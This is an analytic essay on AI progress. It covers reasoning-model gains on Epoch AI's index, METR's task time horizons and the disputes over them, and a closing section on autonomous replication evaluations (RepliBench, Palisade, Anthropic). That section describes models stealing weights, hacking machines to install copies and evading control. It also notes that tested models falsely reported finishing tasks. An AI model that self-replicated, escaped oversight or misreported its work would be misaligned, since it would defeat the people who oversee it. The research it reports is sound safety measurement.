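There is also a step between the lines. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, the line for reasoning models stands at 137.3 and the line for the others at about 132.6. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The scores themselves give a similar answer. o1-mini scored 136.6, and the previous record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, set 12 weeks before. By the measure of a jump in the first section,

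$$J = \frac{136.6 - 130.0}{6} - 0.23 \approx 0.9 \text{ years}.$$

As with the *Great Eastern*, the size of the jump depends on the earlier trend it is measured against. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the record rose by only 3 points a year, which would make the jump equal to two years of progress. An older fit by Epoch AI, using data from December 2021 onward, found about 8 points a year before the change, which would make the jump equal to seven months of progress.

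The older fit put the change in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It required its two lines to meet, so it could not include a step. The newer pair of lines would cross in about February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit with the older constraint will therefore tend to date the change too early, so the April date doesn't mean that anything special happened then.

Some reasoning models share a base with an ordinary model, which makes the effect of the new training easier to see:

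| Ordinary model | ECI | Reasoning model | ECI | Gain | Months of progress at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 135.8 | 7.0 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 141.8 | 7.5 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 | 2 |

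The pair from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is the clearest case because both models come from the same pretraining run and were released 25 days apart. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on R1's reinforcement learning, whereas leading labs often spend tens of millions on pretraining a model. Outsiders have had to guess which base models o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were built on. The gain was not automatic, since the Gemini pair differs by only one point, which is well within the index's margin of error.

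Pretraining a larger model raised the score less. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built by scaling up pretraining, scored five points lower than the full o1, released ten weeks earlier.

### Eight curves and a test on unseen data

The older fit compared a single straight line only with two joined ones. A smooth curve that gradually steepens might have described the data just as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested eight curves on four measures of capability. The measures were the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. In order of the growth they imply, from slowest to fastest, the curves were:

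| Curve | Formula, with $t$ in years | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines, for reasoning models and for others | A step and a kink are both possible |
| Line with an optional bend | One line, or two that meet | At most one kink |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Speeds up very slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Speeds up steadily |
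| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$ | Speeds up, depending on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Speeds up in proportion to the growth so far |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite on a fixed date |

A more flexible curve can almost always match the data it is fitted to more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the models released before a cut-off date and measured the curve's error in predicting later ones. Then it added one more observation to the fitting data and repeated the test. The main score was the typical error over the six months after the cut-off, a period long enough to test forecasting but short enough for the limited data.

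Epoch AI also guarded against quirks in the data by running the whole test on record-setting models only, on the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on two day-by-day series of the best available score. One of these series fills the gaps between records with a sloping line, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress. Epoch AI then dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of those trials.

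On three of the four measures, two separate lines predicted best. They showed a one-time jump in the level and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. But several of the steadily accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The study is strong evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that the change was abrupt.

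The winning fit also had an advantage because it was the only one to use Epoch AI's existing sorting of models into reasoning and non-reasoning. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have known that this distinction would matter. The distinction also doesn't isolate a single change, since labs began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written chains of thought within the same few months.

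WeirdML was the exception, in that a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. The data may also be too limited to show an acceleration, since they cover only about a year before the first reasoning models.

Epoch AI doubts that the acceleration is general, because the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, which labs had targeted and where a computer can check the answers. 80,000 Hours reports that training on checkable problems mostly did not make models good at messy ones, such as booking a flight or organising an event, although many in the industry had hoped it would. This became clear during 2025, and companies had to train for such tasks separately.

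The forum post *General capability* goes further and questions the capability scale. Intervals on the index depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, and people choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. On this view, the index and METR's time horizon may both have accelerated in 2024 because they share a measurement flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it looks. The objection applies less well to DeepSeek's two models, which came out within a month of each other and so were tested on much the same benchmarks.

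### A steeper curve or faster inputs

Growth in total training compute for the largest language models did not speed up in September 2024. If that compute is the input, capability growth sped up suddenly while the input kept growing smoothly. In the first section's formula, $dx/dt$ stayed the same and $f'(x)$ rose, because researchers had found a way to get more capability out of the same compute.

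The alternative is that total training compute is the wrong input to watch. Let $P$, $R$ and $I$ be the compute spent on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, each measured in orders of magnitude. Ability then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f_P\frac{dP}{dt} + f_R\frac{dR}{dt} + f_I\frac{dI}{dt},$$

where each $f$ is the ability that a tenfold increase in that input adds. Before o1, labs spent very little on reinforcement learning for reasoning or on long answers. Both inputs then grew far faster than pretraining had, and ability could speed up even if every $f$ stayed the same.

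This growth would hardly have shown in total training compute. If a lab starts with reinforcement learning at 1% of its pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Another tenfold increase, to 100%, brings the total to just under twice its original level, even though reinforcement learning compute has grown a hundredfold. A third tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5, which would take more than a year at the trend of fivefold growth per year.

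Inference compute also started from a low base. In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) notes that a question to ChatGPT without reasoning cost less than a cent. Three tenfold increases would still leave the cost under $10, which a company might pay to solve a hard programming problem. Davidson and colleagues had already found that more inference compute could substitute for more training compute. In their analysis of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, a small model that wrote a million solutions to each problem beat a model that was trained with 100 times as much compute but wrote only a thousand.

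Fast growth from a small base explains the events of 2024 better. OpenAI's charts show ability rising smoothly with both new inputs, and DeepSeek gained 6.6 points for about $1 million of reinforcement learning. But this is only part of the explanation, because someone first had to find a method that made the spending worthwhile. It was also of little use to outsiders at the time, who could see roughly how much compute went into the largest training runs but not how a lab divided it up. Even now, Epoch AI can only estimate that the extra post-training of one later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, used between 1% and 100% as much compute as its earlier training.

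The episode partly fits Christiano's argument. Crude versions of the method had appeared earlier in published research, and the gain was large in an area where labs had spent little. But he expected a crowded, well-funded field to have already used up such easy gains, and in 2024 the leading labs still had one left that was worth about a year of progress.

### Why the growth should have slowed

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If capability growth sped up because some inputs were growing quickly from almost nothing, it should slow once those inputs become large. If compute has become more productive and the gain lasts, the faster growth can continue.

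In 2025 Josh You made the first kind of forecast in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*. OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute for reasoning training in o3 as in o1, which came out a few months earlier. In a passage quoted in TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst*, he wrote that at this pace reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs used in total, "perhaps within a year". After that it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, which he put at about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that labs soon used up much of this room for faster growth. They put reinforcement learning at about 10% of pretraining compute for o3, and between 10% and 100% for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

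The philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic. As 80,000 Hours summarised his argument in early 2026, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. Labs could go from no thinking time to about a minute, but the world does not have enough chips to give every ordinary question ten or a hundred minutes. When Ord made this point earlier, one critic objected that reinforcement learning also makes models much better at answers of the same length. To check this, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which he assumed was its base. The newer model's maths score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the length of its answers, and the older model's score was only slightly below that line. So the new training seemed to have helped mainly by making longer answers useful, and users have to pay for that extra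 length every time.

Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning might be as little as a millionth as efficient as pretraining in its use of compute. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write hundreds of pages and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. A lab can accept that inefficiency while reinforcement learning uses little compute, but it could not repeat the thousandfold increase that produced the first gains.

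So far the slowdown has not appeared. The highest score on the index rose by just under 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's own models have improved faster than that since October 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out too late to be included in the data used to fit the line for reasoning models, but it scored within a point of that line. In November 2026 Epoch AI still estimated the slope at 14 points a year.

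The index has not sped up further either, which counts against the accelerating curves in the April study. Its records have followed a straight line for nearly two years, as they would after a step followed by a kink, although the errors on individual scores are large enough to hide a gentle curve.

The straight line is harder to explain by fast growth from a small base alone. Compute may have kept growing quickly enough, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, both much slower than tenfold every few months. Labs may also have found better training material. An Epoch AI researcher wrote in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was the more likely reason, and OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data, including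 practice environments for reinforcement learning.

The host of the 80,000 Hours episode set out Ord's case but was not confident in it. He pointed out that companies had scaled pretraining until the returns fell, then training on human feedback, then reasoning, and had found something else to scale each time. If that is how the steady trend arises, its past regularity is little help in predicting when the next method will come or how large an improvement it will bring.

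## The length of tasks that AI can complete

Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024. It measures ability in hours of human work, which are easier to relate to jobs that people might hand over than points on Epoch AI's index. The time horizon and compute have both grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether ability keeps pace with compute.

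### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 automatically scored tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to get a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

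METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed their attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks METR had no usable timings, so researchers estimated the length. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

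Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The model succeeds half the time at $t = h$, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon was one-sixth to one-quarter as long as the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.9.

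The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

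### The series and its doubling times

METR (2026) revised the suite in January, raising the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then retested 14 models, including these:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
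| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the last figures in the table are probably somewhat high. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to about twice it, and have been wider for the strongest models, so the range for Opus 4.6 is at least 6 to 24 hours.

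The speed of the trend depends on where it starts:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Growth per year, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new results. Part of the difference between the suites comes from the choice of tasks. On the revised suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper.

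Growth has also been less even than the long-run average suggests. From GPT-2 in February 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to GPT-4, the horizon doubled about every seven months. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, reached only about five minutes, half a doubling above GPT-4. Over the next 18 months the horizon doubled six times, to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 therefore made up for the slow growth between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but most of it went beyond the old trend. Had the horizon doubled every 196 days from GPT-4 onwards, it would have reached about two and a half hours by the time of Opus 4.6. The measured value is 2.3 doublings higher, which puts Opus 4.6 about 15 months ahead of the old trend.

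### Horizon growth and compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute drives the horizon in two ways. A lab can train a larger model, and it can run more experiments to find better methods. Let $Y$ be the time horizon, $C$ the training compute, $E$ the compute spent on experiments and $A$ the efficiency of the algorithms. Their two assumptions are

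$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-b}E^{\lambda}.$$

The second comes from the economics of research. If $b$ is positive, each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last, so efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if experiments keep growing too. After a while it grows at $\lambda/b$ times the rate of $E$. If a lab also divides its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, the growth rates $g$ obey

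$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{b}\right) g_{C+E},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. Steady growth in both compute and horizon implies that $\varepsilon$ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They had to guess which chips the company used and what it paid for them. On a logarithmic chart, compute and horizon both follow roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope. This is weaker evidence that compute drives the horizon than it looks, because any two quantities that grow exponentially form straight lines on such a chart.

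A better test compares models that differ in compute but not in method, as the Llama 3.1 models from Meta and the Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba nearly do. Across both families, ten times the training compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each group of results. Adjusting for some of the larger models having trained on too little text for their size raised that figure to 95%. But the gains in horizon shrank somewhat at the top end. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the result as decisive, because they inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does.

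They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI with a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one with an 80% horizon of a month would arrive seven years late. Longer horizons are delayed more because the slowdown lengthens every doubling after it. If the doubling time goes from seven months to 14, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late and one six doublings away arrives three and a half years late. In a variant where extra compute gradually yields less progress, the delay for a one-week horizon is seven years instead of two.

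The forecast assumes that experiments rather than researchers limit progress. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do enough research to speed up their own improvement without more chips. Accounting for growth in human researchers changes the forecast only slightly. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

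The model fits 2024 and 2025 less well. For compute alone to cut the doubling time from 196 days to 89, its growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 35-fold a year. At the spending and chip prices given earlier, OpenAI's research compute grew somewhat less than threefold from 2024 to 2025. Yet the time horizon of its models rose about fortyfold in 15 months, from about five minutes for GPT-4o to 214 minutes for GPT-5. The reasoning models of 2024 are the likely cause.

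Compute is a reasonable guide to the length of tasks AI can complete (the horizon) over seven years, but a poor one over 15 months. Whitfill and colleagues fit one constant to the whole period, which averages the flat stretch of 2023 with the steep growth that followed. If the growth of reasoning training was a one-off, the delays they project may be about right. If labs find another such method, a slowdown in compute could have little visible effect on the horizon.

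### Why steady doubling can feel sudden

The fitted curve shows what a steady trend looks like to someone with a particular job to hand over. Take $\beta = 0.86$, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon:

| 50% horizon | Success on a one-hour job | Success on an eight-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 23% | 5% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 14% |
| 4 hours | 77% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 92% | 64% |
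| 64 hours | 97% | 86% |

Each row is two doublings after the one above it, which takes 13 months at the long-run pace and six at the pace since 2024. Someone who delegates a job only if the AI succeeds at least 80% of the time will delegate nothing for years. One-hour jobs reach 80% when the 50% horizon is five hours, and eight-hour jobs reach it when the horizon is 40 hours. That is three doublings, so at the faster pace this person goes from delegating an hour's work to a day's work in nine months.

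Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour by METR's standard method. Three more doublings would bring that to a working day, around the end of 2026 at the faster pace or in autumn 2027 at the long-run pace. Its 50% horizon was about ten times as long, a wider gap than in earlier models, so the table slightly overstates what models like it can do.

When AI can complete tasks of a given length also depends on the kind of work. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that time horizons for tasks in which a model has to see and operate a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a lag of about three to three and a half years at the long-run pace. He also warned that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. An AI that needs half as many interventions may not save half the labor, because its remaining failures will probably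 be more complicated to fix.

### How much the logarithmic scale contributes

Kwa and colleagues plot horizons on a logarithmic scale. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from late 2025, argued that their method produces the exponential trend almost automatically. It recovered much the same trend using only each model's average score and the distribution of task lengths, ignoring which tasks the model had solved.

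METR's tasks run from one second to about 20 hours, which is 16 doublings. If they were spread evenly over those doublings, and a model solved everything up to its horizon and nothing beyond it, each doubling of the horizon would add about six percentage points to its average score. Actual scores rose at close to this rate. A commenter on the post gave averages of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5, whose horizons on the original suite were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. A sceptic could say that a year of enormous spending raised the average score by nine points, while METR's chart shows a threefold rise in the horizon.

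A METR employee, speaking for themselves, replied that the trend does not come from the shape of the fitted curve. Other curves also give exponential growth, because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and average scores rise at a steady rate. This defends the statistics but doesn't answer the commenter's question of whether a doubling should count as a fixed amount of progress. That depends on what longer tasks are worth, which the benchmark can't determine.

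*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests whether equal steps on the time-horizon scale are equally hard for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of 26 models, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. On families of tasks left out of the fitting, their method predicted success better than a version of METR's on all 12 of their scores.

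Even if ability rose steadily, the horizon would cross the flat stretch very quickly, because a small gain in ability there produces a large gain in measured output, as described in the first section. This probably does not explain the faster growth since 2024, though. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's straight-line assumption seems to have smoothed over the flat stretch, so its chart works better as a record of ability than as a literal count of minutes.

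### Few long tasks and wide margins

For much of 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of those that take one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four, most of them hacking contests. Its fitted horizon was 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's sources publicly describe the topic of each task, so a lab could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems. Labs already train heavily on programming for other reasons, so this can happen without anyone trying to game the chart.

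A related concern is that about 15% of the tasks have public solutions, including all five of the hardest machine-learning research tasks. In a March 2026 post, METR (2026) recalculated horizons using only the private tasks. Most changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the recalculation excluded those research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the scores are genuine, since Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem, and that a handful of tasks can change the estimate that much.

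The estimated horizon also depends on the curve fitted to the results. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional failure on one flattens the curve and lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

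The 80% figures are more contested. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another forum post, argued that METR overstates them by roughly ten times because it ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed that the estimates should account for this variation, but when he did so, he got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Until somebody reconciles the two analyses, forecasts of when AI will reliably do a day's work are much less trustworthy than the 50% trend.

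The task lengths are also uncertain. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One correction would cut those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

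Kwa accepts most of this. He said he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and he passed on a colleague's warning that errors in the lengths of the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. He still stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months. An unusually hard or easy set of tasks shifts every model's estimated horizon in the same direction, so the slope is more reliable than any single point. The tasks also span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even fairly large timing errors barely change a doubling time measured over all of them. These arguments are much weaker for the 89-day figure, which is based on two years of models and on the part of the suite with the fewest timed tasks.

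### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-shaped curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

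That comparison favours the S-curve because of how the curves were fitted, which has no bearing on future horizons. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so missing a 170-minute horizon by 10% counts almost two thousand times as much as missing a four-minute one by 10%. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the two misses equal weight. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is not fair and that they want to show a plateau is plausible, not to prove that one is coming.

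METR's answer to such proposals is that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. In this case, the predicted ceiling already looks too low. An S-curve of this type reaches half its maximum at the inflection point. The best horizons on the original suite were about 100 minutes around June 2025, so an inflection then implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on that suite, though with an interval wide enough to include the ceiling. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and even its private-task figure is about twice the ceiling.

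Ge and colleagues' more elaborate model is harder to dismiss. It treats the horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. While both curves grow exponentially, their growth rates add up. The horizon's growth slows when one curve levels off and stops when both have. After that, only new technologies can keep the exponential growth going. The fitted curves reach their turning points in November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning, and the combined forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026.

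The horizon data can't show whether that slowdown began on time. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Epoch AI's index kept rising steadily into November, which counts against a plateau, but the index measures something broader. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already called the revised suite nearly saturated and said that stronger models would need longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that, for tasks longer than 30 hours, difficulty may not keep rising with human time as it does for shorter ones. If difficulty flattened again there, the horizon could jump from days to weeks while ability rose at its usual pace.

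## Autonomous replication

METR's time horizon measures ability on a continuous scale, with no threshold at which something new becomes possible. Safety researchers also worry about abilities that a system either has or lacks. One is autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains the resources to run copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. Such a system would be hard to switch off, because shutting down one copy would leave the others running. Replication requires several skills at once, and testers have measured those skills in models dating back to 2023, so they can check whether smooth progress in the separate skills predicts when a system will be able to replicate.

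### Splitting the ability into parts

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, published a set of tests called *RepliBench* in 2025. It designed them with a variant of fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an event and work backwards to whatever would have to happen first. The institute identified four skills a system needs to replicate on its own. The system has to get its own weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) out of a protected environment, obtain money or computing power, install a working copy on new machines, and keep control of those machines while avoiding human control. RepliBench covers these skills with 65 tasks in 20 groups, run in sealed environments with simulated versions of most outside services.

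The institute tested seven leading models. The best had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups, and on the hardest versions of 9. This is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time meets it if the tries are independent ($1 - 0.933^{10} \approx 0.5$).

Models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as renting computers from a cloud provider or sending a cryptocurrency payment. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They all failed a simple identity check like those banks use, and they struggled to steal weights behind realistic protections or to set up copies that kept running. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the institute's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were strong on obtaining compute and mixed elsewhere.

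Some failures had little to do with skill. Models reported finishing tasks they had not started, stopped early, or identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue. A low score can therefore mean that a model refused a task or that the testers did not elicit its best performance.

The institute claims that a model that can't do all these tasks probably can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all could replicate.

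### From under 5% to over 60%

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. A straight line through those two results rises by about 23 percentage points a year and would reach 100% in spring 2027.

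That line does not show when models will be able to replicate. The best models of 2025 were good at obtaining money and computing power but still weak at installing copies and keeping them running. The AI Security Institute judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. The institute's tests are also simplified versions of the real actions, so even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

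The institute may also underestimate what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't always build special software to get the most out of them. It tested later versions of some older models, which probably made the early scores too high and the measured rise too slow.

### When one skill is missing

An invented example shows how far the average of the parts can run ahead of the whole. Suppose replication needs five skills, and each percentage is the chance that a model succeeds at that skill in one try:

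| Skill | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting computing power | 80% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Getting money | 15% | 75% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Getting its own weights | 5% | 20% | 75% | 95% | 98% |
| Installing a working copy | 0% | 10% | 30% | 90% | 97% |
| Keeping copies running | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% | 92% |
| **Average** | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 97% |
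| **All five in one try** | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 15% | 86% |

The last row is the product of the five chances, as in the earlier calculation for tasks with many steps. This calculation assumes that success at one skill doesn't affect the others. The average rises by 20 points a year until it nears the top. The chance of succeeding at all five skills stays near zero for three years and then rises by 71 points between the fourth year and the fifth, although the average doesn't speed up.

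For a given average, the product is largest when all the skills are equally good, so an average of 60% across five skills allows an overall chance of at most $0.6^5$, or about 8%. The true chance can be much lower if one skill is weak, because it can't exceed the chance of succeeding at that skill. Knowing that the weakest skill is at 2% in the third year helps a forecaster much more than knowing that the average is 60%.

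The last skill also determines when AI can do all five. If researchers found a method that solved that skill in the third year, the chance of doing everything would jump from 0.4% to about 21%, while the average across the five skills would rise by less than 20 points. If the last skill stayed at 2% for a decade, the chance of doing everything would stay at or below 2%, however good the other four became.

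### Tests of the whole sequence in 2026

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety lab in Berkeley, tested several of these stages together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an AI agent broke into another computer, copied a model's weights to it and started a working replica, which could then do the same to the next machine. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. An outside commentator quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* gives those figures for Anthropic's models and says the rate for OpenAI's rose from 0% to 33%.

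A gain of 75 points in a year is about three times as fast as the rise in the institute's average. This fits the pattern in the invented table, but the support is weak because the two groups used different tasks. Palisade also made some of the hard parts easier. Closed models such as Claude have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download. The agents didn't need money because they broke into the computers they used. The researchers told them which machines to attack, and those machines had weak defences.

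Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in comments to The Guardian, reported in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought that even moderate monitoring would make the results look far less alarming, and that copying 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine would be hard to miss.

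Anthropic tested whether much smaller models, which would be easier to move, could spread among poorly secured household devices. It published the results on 12 October, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and stronger models completed it, but only in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some of the security steps.

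Anthropic warned that small models would be able to replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The models could already do the individual steps, so the forecast depends on how quickly they learn to combine them. Anthropic removed security measures from the simplified sequence, so completing it would not show that a model could replicate with those measures in place.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, compares RepliBench with a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, who tested fewer but more complete scenarios. It rates RepliBench as weak evidence against the ability to replicate autonomously and Pan's study as weak evidence for it. Neither study showed a system replicating for long without help across realistic obstacles, and the review calls the remaining gap between tests and real conditions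 "substantial". Both studies date from 2025, so the review's verdict has little bearing on what the models of late 2026 can do.

### Why the threshold may be blurred

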